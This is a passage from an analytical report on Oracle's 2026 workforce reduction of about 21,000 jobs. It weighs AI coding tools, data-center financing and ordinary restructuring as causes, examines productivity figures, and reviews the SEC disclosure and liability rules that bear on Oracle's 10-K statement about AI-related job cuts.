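Stanciuc's article also contains a mistake that could lead to double counting. Its summary places the loss of 21,000 people in "this fiscal year", but the reduction took place in the year to May 31, 2026, as stated in the body of the article. The September layoffs fall in fiscal 2027 and are in addition to the 21,000.

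Oracle may cut more jobs. It had charged $1.8 billion to the plan by the end of May and at most another $94 million by the end of August, which left roughly $900 million of the enlarged $2.8 billion budget. That is somewhat more than it charged in the spring quarter that included the March 31 round. If severance costs about as much per person as before, Oracle has room for cuts on a similar scale. The $2.8 billion is a maximum, though, so Oracle could spend less.

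The September results also give a first indication of the savings. Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, sales and marketing cost $252 million less, research $90 million less and services $47 million less, which comes to about $1.6 billion a year. This understates the savings from the cuts, because pay rises and new hires offset some of them, and any savings on cloud staff are hidden in a cost line that grew by 77 percent. Oracle had also already made some of the cuts by the end of the comparison quarter.

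The estimate of $8 billion to $10 billion in annual payroll savings, which Stanciuc attributes to TD Cowen, looks far too high. That would be $380,000 to $480,000 per person for 21,000 people, or at least $267,000 per person for 30,000, and nearly two-thirds of Oracle's workforce is outside the United States.

Apart from the September round, no new layoffs at Oracle appear to have become public between July and early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the cuts have ended, since a company can lay people off in small groups without attracting much attention. Layoff notices to state governments may provide partial counts for the United States. Oracle's next breakdown of its workforce is due in its fiscal 2027 10-K, in the summer of 2027.

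## How much of the reduction can be put down to AI?

No outsider can say what share of the 21,000 jobs went because of AI, and the public evidence supports only a modest estimate. AI coding tools probably allowed Oracle to manage with fewer product developers, but research and development, which includes them, accounts for only a third of the net reduction. Oracle's need for money to build data centers explains the timing and breadth of the cuts at least as well as these tools do. Some of the jobs would probably have gone in an ordinary restructuring.

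Press coverage often treats these explanations as one. The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) presents the filing as an admission that AI is replacing jobs, and also describes Oracle as moving money from payroll to data centers. These are different claims, because cutting a job to free up money for GPUs doesn't mean that AI now does that job. Oracle may instead have cut staff for reasons unrelated to AI and mentioned AI because it sounded better.

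Each explanation leads one to expect something different:

| Explanation | Where jobs go | When they go | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools do what employees did | Where the tools work well, such as coding and routine support | After teams adopt the tools | Output holds up or grows with fewer people |
| Oracle needs money for data centers | Almost anywhere outside the cloud infrastructure business | When cash runs short or borrowing costs rise | Some of it slows down or stops |
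| Ordinary restructuring | In overlapping, shrinking or expensive units | At any time, including before AI tools existed | It ends with the product, or moves to contractors or cheaper countries |

All three could be true, even of the same job. A shortage of money might determine how many people have to leave, while the tools determine which teams can best spare them.

### What AI tools did inside Oracle

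The best evidence that AI took over work is what Oracle said in March 2026, three weeks before its largest known round of layoffs that year. In its March 10 press release, Oracle said code generators let it build more software "with fewer people". On the earnings call that day, Sicilia, one of the two chief executives, said the tools were "enabling smaller engineering teams to deliver more complete solutions", as Gizmodo reported.

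According to CIO Dive, executives also gave the example of three customer experience applications that small engineering teams had built with AI, one of which Oracle used to launch a new company website. CRN's *Oracle Q3 Earnings* (2026) describes that application as a website generator.

The examples show that a small team can build a new product with AI. They are weaker evidence about layoffs, because a new application has no earlier, larger team to compare with. Oracle didn't say how many people it would have needed without the tools, or what happened to the people it didn't need. It might have used all the time it saved to build more applications, and it said in the March release that it was building more of them.

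Oracle also had a reason to present its use of AI favorably. Investors had sold software shares heavily in February, fearing that AI would make software companies obsolete. Fortune (2026) reported that Oracle's executives repeatedly told investors that customers would not replace its products with programs they built themselves using AI. Smaller teams and faster development were part of the argument that Oracle would gain from AI. The executives' statements could still be true, but they would probably have said much the same if the gains had been half as large.

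AI was improving fast enough to make those gains plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, shortly before Oracle's fiscal 2026 began, that length was about an hour for the best models, and it has risen steeply since. Oracle's developers therefore had much stronger tools at the end of the fiscal year than at the beginning.

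That fits the spring cuts better than the earlier ones. Oracle charged about as much to the restructuring plan between June and November 2025 as between March and May 2026. If better coding tools had been the main cause, most of the cuts would probably have come towards the end of the fiscal year.

Writing code is also only part of developing software. Scott (2026) reports in *Foreign Policy Journal* that Oracle's other chief executive, Magouyrk, told employees in September that AI was speeding up coding but that customers were not seeing the benefit quickly enough. If the account is accurate, the delay is in other steps, perhaps testing, security review or release. A company in that position can do without some programmers but may need more people for the later steps.

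Evidence from outside product development is thinner. The Next Web repeats a story that AI agents took over the work of 47 database administrators in Austin, with three senior architects supervising them. It traces the story to Time and could not verify it. Even if the story is true, 47 jobs are about 0.2 percent of the net reduction.

Some of the people who lost their jobs in the September layoffs had used AI at work, according to LinkedIn profiles that Millward reviewed. A support engineer of about 12 years' standing had used ChatGPT, Claude and other AI products to analyze logs and resolve customers' problems, and a cloud security engineer listed automation with OpenAI's Codex. The profiles show that AI had reached support and security work at Oracle, where it could plausibly save labor, but not whether it made these two engineers dispensable. Rhos Dyke, the consultant who expected the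 cuts to bring more business to outside firms, told Millward that Oracle could be showing signs of AI replacing some engineers, but this is an informed guess from outside the company.

Code generation is the only use of AI that Oracle has described in any detail, and it mostly affects research and development. That group shrank by 7,000. Even if coding tools accounted for all of that, they would explain a third of the net reduction. This is a rough upper limit, since Oracle may have replaced some of the developers it let go, and some engineers may count as cloud or services staff. AI might also have eliminated many jobs in support, sales or administration. Oracle's reference to "certain functions" could include those jobs, but there is little public evidence that AI eliminated them.

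### Did Oracle cut staff to pay for data centers?

Oracle's operations brought in $32.0 billion in cash in fiscal 2026, and its capital expenditure was $55.7 billion. Free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus $23.7 billion, compared with minus $0.4 billion the year before. To cover the gap, Oracle sold $43.0 billion of notes, a form of debt, and $5.0 billion of preferred stock. It owed $130 billion in principal by the end of May.

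The yearly cost of employing 21,000 people is small compared with these sums. Oracle doesn't publish its average cost per employee, so the table uses an assumed $150,000 each for pay, benefits and stock. This is a round figure for a workforce that is nearly two-thirds outside the United States. At that rate, the saving is $3.15 billion a year.

| Oracle's finances in fiscal 2026 | Amount | Payroll saving as a share |
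|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $55.7 billion | 6% |
| Increase in capital expenditure over fiscal 2025 | $34.4 billion | 9% |
| Shortfall in free cash flow | $23.7 billion | 13% |
| New notes | $43.0 billion | 7% |
| One year's interest on those notes | about $2.4 billion | about 130% |

(The interest is calculated from the rates given in the 10-K and leaves out $500 million of notes with a floating rate.)

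At $100,000 or $200,000 a person, the saving would be $2.1 billion or $4.2 billion, still less than a tenth of capital expenditure, so layoffs could not have paid for Oracle's data centers. But the saving would more than cover the interest on the notes Oracle issued that year, and lenders care whether a company can cover its interest. The cuts therefore make more sense as a way to help Oracle pay interest on its debt than as a way to avoid borrowing.

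Before the March round, analysts already expected Oracle to cut jobs to free cash for AI spending. In early February, TD Cowen estimated that Oracle's deal with OpenAI could require $156 billion in capital spending and that layoffs might free $8 billion to $10 billion, as reported in Capacity's *Could Oracle cut 30,000 jobs to fund AI data centre growth?* (2026). Quinn's *Oracle Eyes Mass Layoffs to Fund Data Centre Push* describes the $8 billion to $10 billion as cash flow, which need not mean every year. That amount is far too high for an annual saving, but if Oracle saved $150,000 a year for each of 30,000 people, it would reach the estimate in about two years.

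The credit market also showed signs of strain. Several US banks had reportedly begun charging more to lend to Oracle's data-center projects or had withdrawn from them (The Next Web, 2026). Oracle's own borrowing also became more expensive. Its notes due in February 2066 pay 6.85 percent, while those due in September 2065, sold earlier in the fiscal year, pay 6.10 percent. Some of that difference may come from general changes in interest rates. On March 9, the day before Oracle announced its results, *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt* (Gerut, 2026) described scrutiny of the company's heavy borrowing and negative free cash flow. On March 11, Oracle raised its restructuring budget by $500 million.

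The order of events suggests a link, especially since analysts gave their reason in advance. But the plan dates from the summer of 2025, before the worst of the pressure, which weakens the case.

Oracle was not short of cash in the ordinary sense, either. It ended the year with $31.9 billion in cash and marketable securities, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and hadn't sold any of the $20 billion in common stock it had arranged to offer since February. Customers were also paying for much of the equipment under its latest large AI contracts. With those resources, Oracle could have kept 21,000 employees for another year.

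The pressure came mainly from future spending. Oracle had signed another $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers. The Next Web reported in June that Oracle expected capital expenditure of roughly $70 billion in fiscal 2027, plus $20 billion to $25 billion that customers would repay. Layoffs also take time to save money. Oracle paid $1.3 billion in cash under its restructuring plans in fiscal 2026, which must have used up much of what it saved on wages that year. The full saving comes later, when many of the new leases begin.

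The Next Web's June article reports that Oracle largely spared the cloud infrastructure and AI teams and expanded some of them. In March, employees posted about cuts of at least 30 percent in some other units, including one called Revenue and Health Sciences. Large cuts across whole units look more like the result of a budget target than of managers working out, task by task, what a tool can do. But people who lose their jobs tend to see the size of a cut and not the reasoning behind it. The September round later reached infrastructure too.

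After the March layoffs, the analyst firm Constellation Research wrote, "Oracle is clearly choosing GPUs over people." Even if that is right, Oracle's 10-K refers to something different, the use of AI in the company's own operations. Jobs cut to pay for data centers should count in a study of how the AI boom harms employees, but not in an estimate of how fast AI is automating office work.

### Ordinary reasons for the cuts

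Oracle restructures in most years and did so long before it had AI tools. Its restructuring expense was $404 million in fiscal 2024 and $299 million in fiscal 2025, an average of about $350 million. In fiscal 2026 it was $1,779 million. If the usual turnover of products and teams continued at its earlier pace, it would account for about a fifth of the 2026 expense. That leaves about four-fifths to explain, and unusually high turnover of products and teams could be part of the explanation.

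Several of the reasons Oracle lists in its risk factor applied that year, including management changes. Magouyrk and Sicilia became chief executives in September 2025, and Mark Hura took charge of sales and other field operations the same month. New leaders often reorganize, and sales and marketing lost 19 percent of its staff. These changes came too late to explain why Oracle adopted the plan, but they could help explain why the plan grew.

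Oracle also lists changes in products and strategy among its reasons for the reduction. Revenue from software licenses fell 9 percent, while a few very large cloud contracts made up most of the new business. A company that signs one contract worth tens of billions of dollars needs fewer salespeople than one that sells the same amount in thousands of licenses. This shift would reduce the sales force even if no salesperson used AI tools.

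Constellation Research suggests that Oracle may simply be shrinking back after buying Cerner, a health-records company, for $28.3 billion in 2022, and notes that Oracle had 136,000 employees in 2019. Oracle's headcount is now slightly below its level before the acquisition, according to IANS's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs in a year, cites AI-driven workforce reductions* (2026). TD Cowen estimated that 8,000 to 10,000 of the people Oracle let go worked in its health business, which would equal 38 to 48 percent of the net reduction.

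If that estimate is right, AI's share of the reduction depends more on the health business than on any other part of the company. The estimate is hard to check because Oracle doesn't report headcount for that business, and it doesn't show why the jobs were cut. Oracle may have removed duplicate jobs left over from the merger, but four years is a long time to wait. It may have wanted the money the cuts would save. Quinn reports that TD Cowen also raised the possibility of selling Cerner outright. AI could also have played a part, since Ellison said in March that Oracle's coding tools were helping it automate whole health-care systems.

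Moving jobs abroad explains less of the reduction, because Oracle's workforce outside the United States also fell, by 12,000. If Oracle had moved jobs on a large scale, that workforce would have grown or at least held steady. Oracle cut jobs at a somewhat higher rate in the United States than abroad, but the share of employees abroad rose only from 64 to 65 percent. Oracle writes in the 10-K that it hires in countries where expertise costs less "to manage expenses", so it may have moved particular teams there.

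Contractors took over some work. In the services business, employee-related expenses fell by $54 million and spending on outside contractors rose by $37 million. At $100,000 a year each, $37 million would pay for 370 contractors for a full year, compared with a reduction of 3,000 employees. But if Oracle brought them in only after the March 31 layoffs, the same money would pay for about 2,200 contractors for two months. Oracle gives no similar figure for the rest of the company.

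### Is this AI washing?

AI washing means overstating the part that AI plays in a product or a decision, in this case a decision to cut jobs. The suspicion is understandable because shareholders would rather hear that Oracle has become more efficient than that it borrowed too much or hired too many people. Oracle also sells AI, and customers who hear that AI lets it run on fewer people may want to buy the same thing. Constellation Research wrote that it remained to be seen whether AI had made Oracle more efficient or whether the company just needed to cut costs however it could.

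Oracle's disclosures give the suspicion some support. For at least half a year, Oracle described the restructuring plan without mentioning AI. It changed the description after software investors had begun to worry about which companies AI would hurt.

Oracle put its statement about AI in the middle of a long list of risks and left AI out of management's explanation of the restructuring expense. A company that wanted credit for replacing people with AI would surely have put the statement where people would notice it. Only the March press release, which talks of smaller and more agile teams, reads like an advertisement. It also mentions a particular technology and a particular group of employees, which a purely cosmetic claim would not need.

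It seems unlikely, then, that Oracle made up AI's role. Exaggeration is harder to rule out, because Oracle could have exaggerated without saying anything false. Oracle didn't give a size for the effect, and much of the overstatement has come from headlines that added one.

### What the accounts show about productivity

If AI had taken over a large amount of work, Oracle should have produced at least as much as before with fewer people, and at first sight it did.

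| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee | $354,000 | $478,000 | +35% |
| The same, without cloud infrastructure revenue | $291,000 | $349,000 | +20% |
| Services revenue per services employee | $141,000 | $169,000 | +19% |
| Research expense per research employee | $197,000 | $239,000 | +21% |

All four rows divide a whole year's revenue or expense by the number of employees on the last day of the year, which is a serious problem when so many people leave late in the year. Someone who lost a job on March 31 had worked ten of the twelve months and helped earn the year's revenue, but isn't in the headcount. Dividing fiscal 2026 revenue by the average of the opening and closing headcounts gives about $445,000 per employee instead of $478,000, and even that is probably too high because so many of the cuts came in spring.

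The effect is clearest in the research figures. Research staff fell by 14 percent while research expense rose by 4 percent, from $9.9 billion to $10.3 billion. Oracle may, to some extent, have replaced cheaper researchers with more expensive ones or with machines. Spending on computer equipment for research rose by $132 million, and the cost of stock grants to research staff rose by $167 million.

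Splitting the year at the end of February resolves most of the puzzle. In the tables attached to its March press release, Oracle (2026) reported that research expense for the nine months to February was 6 percent higher than a year earlier. Subtracting those nine months from the full year leaves $2,614 million for the last quarter, 1.5 percent less than the $2,654 million in the same quarter of fiscal 2025. About three-quarters of the $320 million decline in sales and marketing expense also came in the last quarter. Costs began to fall when people left, and by May most of the savings were still to come.

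Cloud infrastructure, which supplied 79 percent of Oracle's revenue growth, also distorts the comparison. Customers who rent GPUs are paying mainly for chips, buildings and electricity, so this revenue can grow by billions of dollars with few new employees. If Oracle had kept all 162,000 employees, its revenue per employee would still have risen to about $416,000, a rise half as large as the actual one. Revenue per employee rose largely because Oracle had much more equipment for each employee. Infrastructure expenses also rose, by $5.7 billion, and Oracle's operating margin stayed at 31 percent.

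Without infrastructure revenue, as in the table's second row, revenue per employee still rises 20 percent. But nearly all of that comes from the smaller headcount, because the remaining revenue grew by only 4 percent. That revenue also doesn't change quickly when employees leave. Software support brought in $19.8 billion, mostly from contracts that customers pay for in advance and nearly always renew. If Oracle had dismissed a third of its developers and replaced them with nothing, support revenue would have looked much the same for a year or more. Research takes even longer to affect revenue, and Oracle warns investors that its current projects may not bring in significant revenue for several years. The steady revenue therefore doesn't show that AI, or anyone else, was doing the former developers' work.

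Services is the fairest test because its revenue comes mostly from consultants' work. Services staff fell by 8 percent and expenses fell slightly, while revenue rose by 10 percent, or 8 percent at constant exchange rates. The profit margin rose from 19 to 27 percent. In the last quarter, which included the March 31 layoffs, revenue was 13 percent higher than a year earlier, while costs rose by only $9 million.

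That is a real improvement, and AI tools may well have contributed. So may higher prices, fuller schedules for the remaining consultants, or the extra contractors. Lower losses on unpaid bills accounted for $53 million of the improvement. The test also includes only two months after the March layoffs. If the business let good people go too hastily, the lost contracts and unhappy customers would probably come later.

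So the accounts would look much the same whether AI had a large or a small effect on productivity. Results for fiscal 2027 will be a better guide because they will cover a full year without the people who left in fiscal 2026. But the September layoffs will make those results harder to interpret too, because the people laid off will have worked for part of the year.

### What would settle AI's share

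Oracle probably has most of the records needed for a reasonable estimate. The most useful would be a list of the positions it eliminated, with the date, the team and what happened to the work. The list would show which positions had tasks that an AI tool now performs, and which Oracle filled again in another country, handed to a contractor or abolished along with a product. It should also include vacancies that Oracle chose not to fill, since these involve no severance payments.

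Such a list would still depend on the reasons managers wrote down. A better test would compare teams that got AI tools early with similar teams that got them late. Oracle must know when each group of developers or support staff received them. If the early teams shrank sooner but still shipped as much software or resolved as many requests, with no more errors, that would be good evidence that the tools caused the reduction. If both groups shrank at the same time, a budget decision would be the more likely cause. Data on hiring over the following two years would also help, because a company that has truly automated a job doesn't need to advertise it again.

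The budget papers would show which decision came first, but Oracle has published nothing about this. Finance may have set a savings target and told managers to meet it, or it may have counted the savings after managers reported that they needed fewer people.

Even with all these records, the answer might not be a single percentage. Suppose Oracle orders a support team to cut its costs by a fifth to free money for data centers, and the manager can do it only because a chatbot now handles the simple requests. If either the order or the chatbot had been missing, everybody would have stayed. The data centers and the chatbot are then each responsible for all of the job cuts, so their shares add up to more than 100 percent. The question has a definite answer only in a narrower form, such as how many of these people would still work at Oracle if it had not adopted AI tools but had needed just as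 much money.

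## What does a statement gain by being in a regulatory filing?

Oracle took on more legal risk by stating in its 10-K, rather than only in a press release, that AI had reduced its workforce. Three executives had to certify the report, and investors have more ways to sue over a false statement in it. Oracle therefore probably did not invent the reductions. But the legal risk is little evidence of how large they were, because Oracle gave no number that anyone could prove wrong.

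### What the rules required Oracle to disclose

No SEC rule requires a company to report how many jobs AI has eliminated. Regulation S-K, which sets out most of what a company must disclose outside its financial statements, deals with jobs only indirectly.

| Item of Regulation S-K | What a company must disclose | What Oracle disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 101, business | The number of employees and any workforce measures that management focuses on, if material | 141,000 employees, with no comparison to the year before |
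| 105, risk factors | Material factors that make an investment risky, and how each affects the company | AI has reduced the workforce and may continue to |
| 303, management's discussion | Known trends that materially affect results, and the reasons for material changes in the accounts | Restructuring expense rose because of a plan that mostly served the cloud business |

The SEC's last revision of its rule on risk factors, *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), was meant to discourage boilerplate. It requires companies to put risks that could apply to any business at the end, under a separate heading. Oracle put its restructuring risk among its own business risks instead. A company with more than 15 pages of risk factors must also summarize them in no more than two pages. Oracle's summary is a list of its risk-factor headings, so an investor who reads only the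 summary will learn that restructurings "can be disruptive" but nothing about AI's effect on jobs.

Item 303 comes closest to requiring an explanation of the cuts. When a line in the accounts changes materially, management must describe the underlying reasons, with figures. Oracle attributed the $1.5 billion rise in restructuring and other expenses to "higher restructuring expenses from actions we took", which mostly repeats that the expense rose. Under SEC staff guidance on restructuring charges, companies should also quantify the savings they expect, but Oracle gave no figure. If each departing employee cost $150,000 a year, the savings would be about 15 percent of Oracle's fiscal 2026 operating income, which is probably material.

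The SEC can act against a company that leaves out something Item 303 requires. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue for securities fraud over a pure omission, though they can sue over a half-truth. In the court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents has made a pure omission, while one who tells them only that he had dessert has told a half-truth.

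Oracle's annual report links AI to job "reductions" but doesn't say how many. If AI turned out to have eliminated 15,000 jobs, an investor could argue that the statement was a half-truth. That investor would have had a much weaker case if Oracle had never mentioned AI and jobs.

Accounting standards, rather than Regulation S-K, govern Note 7. The standards require a company to describe a restructuring and the facts and circumstances that led to it. Oracle's phrase about adopting AI "across certain functions" is part of that description.

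### Who certified the report

Magouyrk, Sicilia and Maxson each certified that, to their knowledge, the report contained no untrue statement of a material fact and left out no material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. Unlike the audit opinion, this certification covers the risk factors.

All three signed a second certification, under a criminal law, that the report complies with the reporting requirements and fairly presents Oracle's finances. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet those requirements can go to prison for up to ten years, or twenty if the violation is willful. Prosecutors have seldom used this law, and they probably wouldn't use it over a vague sentence about AI.

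The words "to their knowledge" matter because three people cannot know why each of thousands of employees lost a job. One of them, Maxson, joined Oracle only in April, after the March layoffs had begun. All three rely on the company's disclosure controls, the procedures for getting information from the rest of the business to the people who write the report. Oracle's Disclosure Committee helps supervise these procedures, and management judged them effective as of May 31.

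Somebody at Oracle probably had to produce support for the words "have resulted". That support could have been a careful count of jobs, or an email from a head of engineering confirming that some teams had shrunk since adopting code generators, which would be enough to make the sentence true.

### "Filed" and "furnished"

A company files its 10-K with the SEC but normally only "furnishes" an earnings press release. The public can read a furnished document on EDGAR, but one source of liability does not apply to it. Oracle could have filed its June 10 release, but it almost certainly furnished it, because companies have little reason to accept extra liability. Oracle also furnished one part of the 10-K itself, the executives' second certification.

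The extra liability comes from Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which lets investors recover losses from anyone responsible for a false or misleading statement of a material fact in a filed document. Investors don't have to prove intent to deceive. A defendant can avoid liability by proving that they acted in good faith and didn't know the statement was false.

Investors rarely sue under Section 18, because they must show that they knew of the particular statement and relied on it when they traded. Few shareholders could show that they bought Oracle stock because of a sentence on page 22.

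Most investors who sue do so under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud. It covers false and misleading statements of material fact, in any medium, in connection with buying or selling securities. In 2018 the SEC used it against Elon Musk over Twitter posts about taking Tesla private. Investors must show that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly, but courts usually presume that they relied on the market price, which makes class actions practical.

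Rule 10b-5 therefore applied to Oracle's March press release about building software "with fewer people" as much as it does to the 10-K.

| Source of liability | 10-K | Earnings press release | Staff memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if it reaches investors |
| Section 18 | Yes | Normally no | No |
| Section 11, when the company sells new securities | Yes | Normally no | No |
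| Executives' certifications | Yes | No | No |

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 may matter more to Oracle than Section 18. Companies sell new stock and bonds to the public under a registration statement, and large companies routinely make their latest 10-K part of that document by reference. If a material statement in the 10-K is false, buyers of those securities can then sue the company without proving intent or carelessness.

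Oracle (2026) said in its June 10 release that it expected to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, including up to $20 billion from selling common stock gradually on the market. A false sentence in the 10-K could therefore be expensive. But buyers who sue must show that their securities came from that offering. This is easy with a new bond but very hard with new shares, which mix with nearly 2.9 billion existing ones. Oracle did not expect to issue more debt in 2026.

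Only people who bought or sold Oracle's securities can sue for damages under these provisions, so an employee whom Oracle dismissed with an email about "a broader organizational change" has no claim under them for being given the wrong reason.

### A past fact and a forecast in one sentence

The law treats the two halves of Oracle's sentence about AI differently, because "have resulted" is a claim about the past and "may continue to result" is about the future.

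Congress limited liability for forward-looking statements in 1995 because companies were avoiding forecasts for fear of lawsuits. In a private suit, a company is not liable for such a statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings about what could turn out differently. It is also not liable if the investor can't prove that the company actually knew the statement was false. These protections do not apply to cases the SEC brings.

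Oracle invokes the legal shield for forward-looking statements on the first page of its 10-K. It lists "may", "will" and "continues" among the words that mark such statements, and it excludes statements of historical fact. "May continue to result" qualifies easily, but "have resulted" doesn't because it describes something that has already happened. Oracle can't protect that phrase by placing it beside a forecast. In a 2017 case about the software company Quality Systems, a federal appeals court held that when a statement mixes fact and forecast, the factual part stays outside the shield.

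Oracle therefore has less protection for the more informative half of the sentence, about reductions AI has already caused. If AI had not reduced the workforce at all by June 22, that half was false when Oracle made the statement, and no warning elsewhere in the report would fix that. Oracle wrote only that AI "may" cause further reductions, so the other half would not be false even if none followed.

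The law's protection for forward-looking statements also excludes anything in financial statements prepared under US accounting rules, including notes such as Note 7. That note describes the purpose of a plan that was still under way, and the law counts management's plans for future operations as forward-looking. Oracle could have claimed protection for a statement in management's discussion that it planned to become more efficient by adopting AI, but not for the same statement in Note 7.

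The same goes for the estimate in Note 7 that the restructuring plan would cost up to $2.1 billion. The September increase to about $2.8 billion doesn't make the June estimate fraudulent, because an honest estimate can turn out wrong, and management approved the additional measures only after August. But if an investor found evidence that Oracle had already decided on the September layoffs by June 22, the shield would not help Oracle defend the estimate.

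Losing that legal protection makes a statement riskier for the company but not necessarily more informative. Oracle wrote that it meant to improve efficiency "including through" AI in "certain functions". To prove that false, an investor would have to show that AI played no real part in the plan, not just that its part was small.

### Risks that had already happened

Companies also have a legal reason to use the past tense in risk factors. Courts have let investors sue companies that warned that something *might* happen when it already had.

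Google discovered in 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. In its next two quarterly reports, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors, which described data breaches as a possibility, had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let a shareholder suit proceed, reasoning that describing a risk as purely hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle the suit.

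The same court went further in 2023. Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders could misuse its users' data and that this could harm its business. Shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had misused the data. Facebook replied that its warning about harm was accurate because the misuse had not harmed its business at the time of the report. Two of the three judges let the shareholders' case proceed. The Supreme Court heard arguments in November 2024 but dismissed the case later that month without deciding it, so the ruling still applies in the western states.

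Both rulings concerned whether a suit could continue. Neither court found that the company had deceived anyone.

Other courts are less strict. In an unpublished 2015 decision about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that investors would read risk factors as warnings about the future, not as reports on the present. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, took a middle position in 2017. It agreed that a company may not describe a risk as hypothetical once it has happened, but it looked closely at which risk the company had warned about. The medical device maker Globus had warned that losing distributors could hurt its sales. It had already dropped a distributor, but sales had not yet suffered, so the court did not find the warning misleading.

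Under the Third Circuit's approach, Oracle might have been safe with "may result", because the harm in its risk factor is lost expertise and lower productivity, and the job cuts are only the cause. "May" would have been riskier under the Ninth Circuit's approach. Oracle had announced in March that AI was letting it develop software with fewer people, and an investor could have contrasted that statement with a 10-K that described AI-related reductions as only a possibility. A company that investors can sue in several parts of the country has good reason to word its filings to satisfy the strictest court.

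These cases may have influenced Oracle's wording, but that is only an inference, because Oracle has not explained why it added the sentence. It may have wanted to be accurate, or somebody may have reused a familiar formula, like the one in the next paragraph of the 10-K, where Oracle writes that restructurings "have resulted, and may in the future result" in lower productivity.

The cases also give a company's lawyers reason to write "have resulted" even if AI has shrunk only a few teams, because leaving out something that happened could lead to a lawsuit, while mentioning something minor carries almost no risk. The phrase is therefore good evidence that AI-related reductions had occurred but poor evidence that they were large.

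### Is the sentence just boilerplate?

A skeptic could fairly dismiss the whole passage as legal defense. Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves. Good warnings help shield them from liability for their forecasts, and adding one more takes little effort. Many risk factors describe things the company doesn't expect to matter much, so the presence of AI in the list doesn't prove that Oracle considered its effect on jobs material.

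The audit adds little to the statement's credibility because Ernst & Young gave no opinion on why jobs had ended. Auditing standards require the firm to read the rest of the annual report and consider whether anything in it is materially inconsistent with the accounts. The risk factor is clearly consistent with them, since Note 7 also mentions AI, but management wrote both, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

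Still, self-protection explains the forecast better than it explains the statement about the past. If AI had not reduced the workforce, "may result" would have given Oracle all the protection it needed. Oracle would have gained nothing by falsely writing "have resulted" in a report that three executives had to certify, and the statement could have hurt the morale of its 141,000 employees.

Oracle had therefore almost certainly eliminated some jobs, or left some vacant, because of AI. The same argument does not show how large the effect was. An executive could certify Oracle's actual sentence after a short conversation, but might refuse to certify "AI eliminated 10,000 jobs" without seeing the evidence.

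### SEC cases about false AI claims

The SEC has punished companies and executives for AI washing, though its best-known cases concern products and services:

- In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 between them over false claims about how they used AI.
- In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and poor finances.
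- In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They alleged that Saniger had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers did most of it by hand.

Presto's case is the most similar to Oracle's because it depended on whether a machine had replaced human labor. The SEC could test Presto's claim by counting the orders that needed a person, but it could not test Oracle's sentence that way because Oracle didn't specify which work AI does or how much of it.

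A fraud case over AI's role in layoffs would also have to show that the misstatement was material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. If a company attributed 5,000 job cuts to AI when it was really short of money, investors could well have mistaken weakness for efficiency and paid too much for the stock, which would make a fraud case plausible. Oracle's wording gives investors much less to rely on, and its 10-K reports its debts and negative free cash flow in detail.

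### Should companies have to disclose more?

Six months before Oracle filed its 10-K, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee proposed that companies report on AI's effect on their workforce. The vote was 14 to 2, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*.

The committee wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, disclose whether the board oversees it, and report its material effects on their operations and products. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the effects on operations would include workforce reductions and retraining. The law firm says the committee wanted a standard because only 40 percent of S&P 500 companies, by one count, made AI-related disclosures, and the committee found those disclosures "uneven and inconsistent".

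SEC Chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea the same day, arguing that existing rules already require companies to report such information if it is material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Commissioner Hester Peirce questioned whether the SEC should "force conformity" when industries adopt AI so differently. Atkins held the same position the following spring, when he said in a speech that "disclosure checklists" were no substitute for asking whether a reasonable shareholder would consider the information important, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026).

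Oracle's 10-K offers evidence for both sides. The existing rules led Oracle to make a statement about AI and jobs without any special requirement. But they also let Oracle decide what was material, and it gave no number.

The committee's proposal might not have produced a number either, since it too would have required companies to disclose only material effects. A definition of AI would have helped, because "AI technologies" could mean anything from a code generator to the automation that software companies have used for decades. The proposal would probably have come too late for this 10-K anyway, because the committee suggested giving companies up to a year to prepare.

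Since then the SEC has moved towards requiring less disclosure. In January 2026 it invited comments on all of Regulation S-K, with the aim of removing immaterial disclosures. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists the human capital item among those the agency could reconsider. Oracle reports its headcount under that item, so if the SEC dropped it, investors might no longer be able to calculate a reduction like the 21,000.

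In May 2026 the SEC also proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, as the CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026) explains. We know from Oracle's quarterly reports that it described its restructuring plan without mentioning AI until at least the end of November 2025. With fewer reports, it would be harder to tell when a company changed its description of a plan.

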